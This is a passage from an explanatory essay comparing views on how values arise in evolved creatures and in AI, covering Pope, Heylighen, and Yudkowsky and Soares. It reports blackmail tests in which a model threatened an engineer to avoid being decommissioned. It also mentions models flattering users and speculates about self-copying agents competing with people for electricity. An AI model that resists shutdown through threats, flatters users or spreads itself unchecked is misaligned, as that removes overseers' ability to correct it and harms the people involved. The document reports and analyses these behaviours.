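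Pope also favours copying how people come to have values, because human values may have important features that nobody has noticed, and copying the process could reproduce those too. On the podcast AXRP, he compared this to having a painter copy a painting instead of photographing it. The photograph captures the colours better, but the painter's copy may also have the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that a good camera is much easier to get than a good painter. Pope and Byrnes also disagree about how much remains to be copied. Pope thinks current deep learning already resembles human learning in most ways that matter, while Byrnes thinks the key circuits are still unknown.

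### Values as stand-ins for selection

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel draws a much more reassuring lesson from evolution. In his paper, he explains values as "vicarious selectors", the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for anything inside an organism that rejects a bad option before natural selection does. For example, an animal's dislike of bitter tastes can make it spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it.

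These selectors come in layers. The oldest is the cell membrane, which lets food in and keeps some poisons out. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn. A later layer lets it see a thorny bush, imagine the pain and walk around it. In people, beliefs and social norms add further layers. Each layer can go wrong, but the others often catch the mistake. Heylighen stresses that the layers never add up to a single score.

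In this account, living things have such selectors because they must constantly rebuild themselves or die. Language models don't maintain themselves, and their developers select them for usefulness. Heylighen concludes that the models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, and that their goals come from their users. He worries more that they flatter people and confirm their delusions.

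He also argues that a machine that pursues only one goal, such as making paperclips, could never be intelligent enough to be dangerous. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. The real world has vastly more, so any intelligent system needs values to narrow them to the few worth considering. Language models get their values from human writing, which does not recommend killing people to make paperclips.

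The arithmetic is right, but it only rules out examining every possibility. Chess programs whose only goal is winning beat every human player because they learn which moves are promising. What they learn contains nothing about human welfare. The blackmail tests also pose a problem for Heylighen's argument. A model that had learned from human writing, and had no body to maintain, still threatened Kyle, reasoning that it couldn't serve American interests once he had decommissioned it. Its goal came from someone else, as Heylighen would expect, but that goal alone gave it a reason to protect itself.

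Heylighen holds that having feelings means experiencing events as good or bad for one's own continued existence. A prompt can't threaten or sustain a language model, so it can't hurt the model. A conversation also doesn't change the model's connections, so if a chatbot says it is upset and the user deletes the chat, no trace of the upset remains. Heylighen therefore thinks we can dismiss worries about AI suffering for now, though he doesn't claim that only living things could ever feel.

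That conclusion depends on the theory that feeling requires a self-maintaining body, which is one of several competing theories. The missing trace is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a patient with severe amnesia can be in pain and remember nothing of it later.

### Where kindness came from

Like Heylighen, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that AI didn't evolve as people did, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, argues that human love and friendship depended on conditions that AI training lacks.

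Some of those conditions were social. Our ancestors lived in small groups where they needed allies. Other social animals turned out differently. Male lions, for example, routinely kill cubs fathered by other males. Another condition was that the genome was too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the simplest way to make someone look like a good friend was to make them a good friend. Training can adjust billions of connections separately, so a network has room to learn what a friend would say in a vast number of situations without caring about anyone. The supplement compares this to predicting what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

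For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect much from raising AIs in simulated tribes. They doubt that even evolution would produce human values a second time, and they expect that biologists have missed at least one vital cause of those values. This is a serious objection to Pope's painter analogy, because the painter may leave out a vital step.

If a machine has no inherited reason to dominate people because it never competed for food or mates, it has no inherited reason to be kind to them either. Heylighen and the supplement each use one half of this argument. The machine's behavior then depends on its training and the goals people give it.

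The argument about the genome is a plausible guess about history, but a network with room for a million separate patterns may still learn a simple rule if the rule works. The advice experiment suggests that this sometimes happens, because three million tokens of advice could hardly have covered every temptation. The model must have learned something more general, whether or not it amounts to caring. Lindsey's judgement, however, suggests that training often produces the narrower patterns instead.

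Heylighen does see one way machines could become dangerous on their own. If AI agents could copy themselves, and the copies varied, those that made the most copies would become the most common, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Natural selection would then act on machines, and it could give them a drive to compete with people for electricity even if no one had designed a reward for it.
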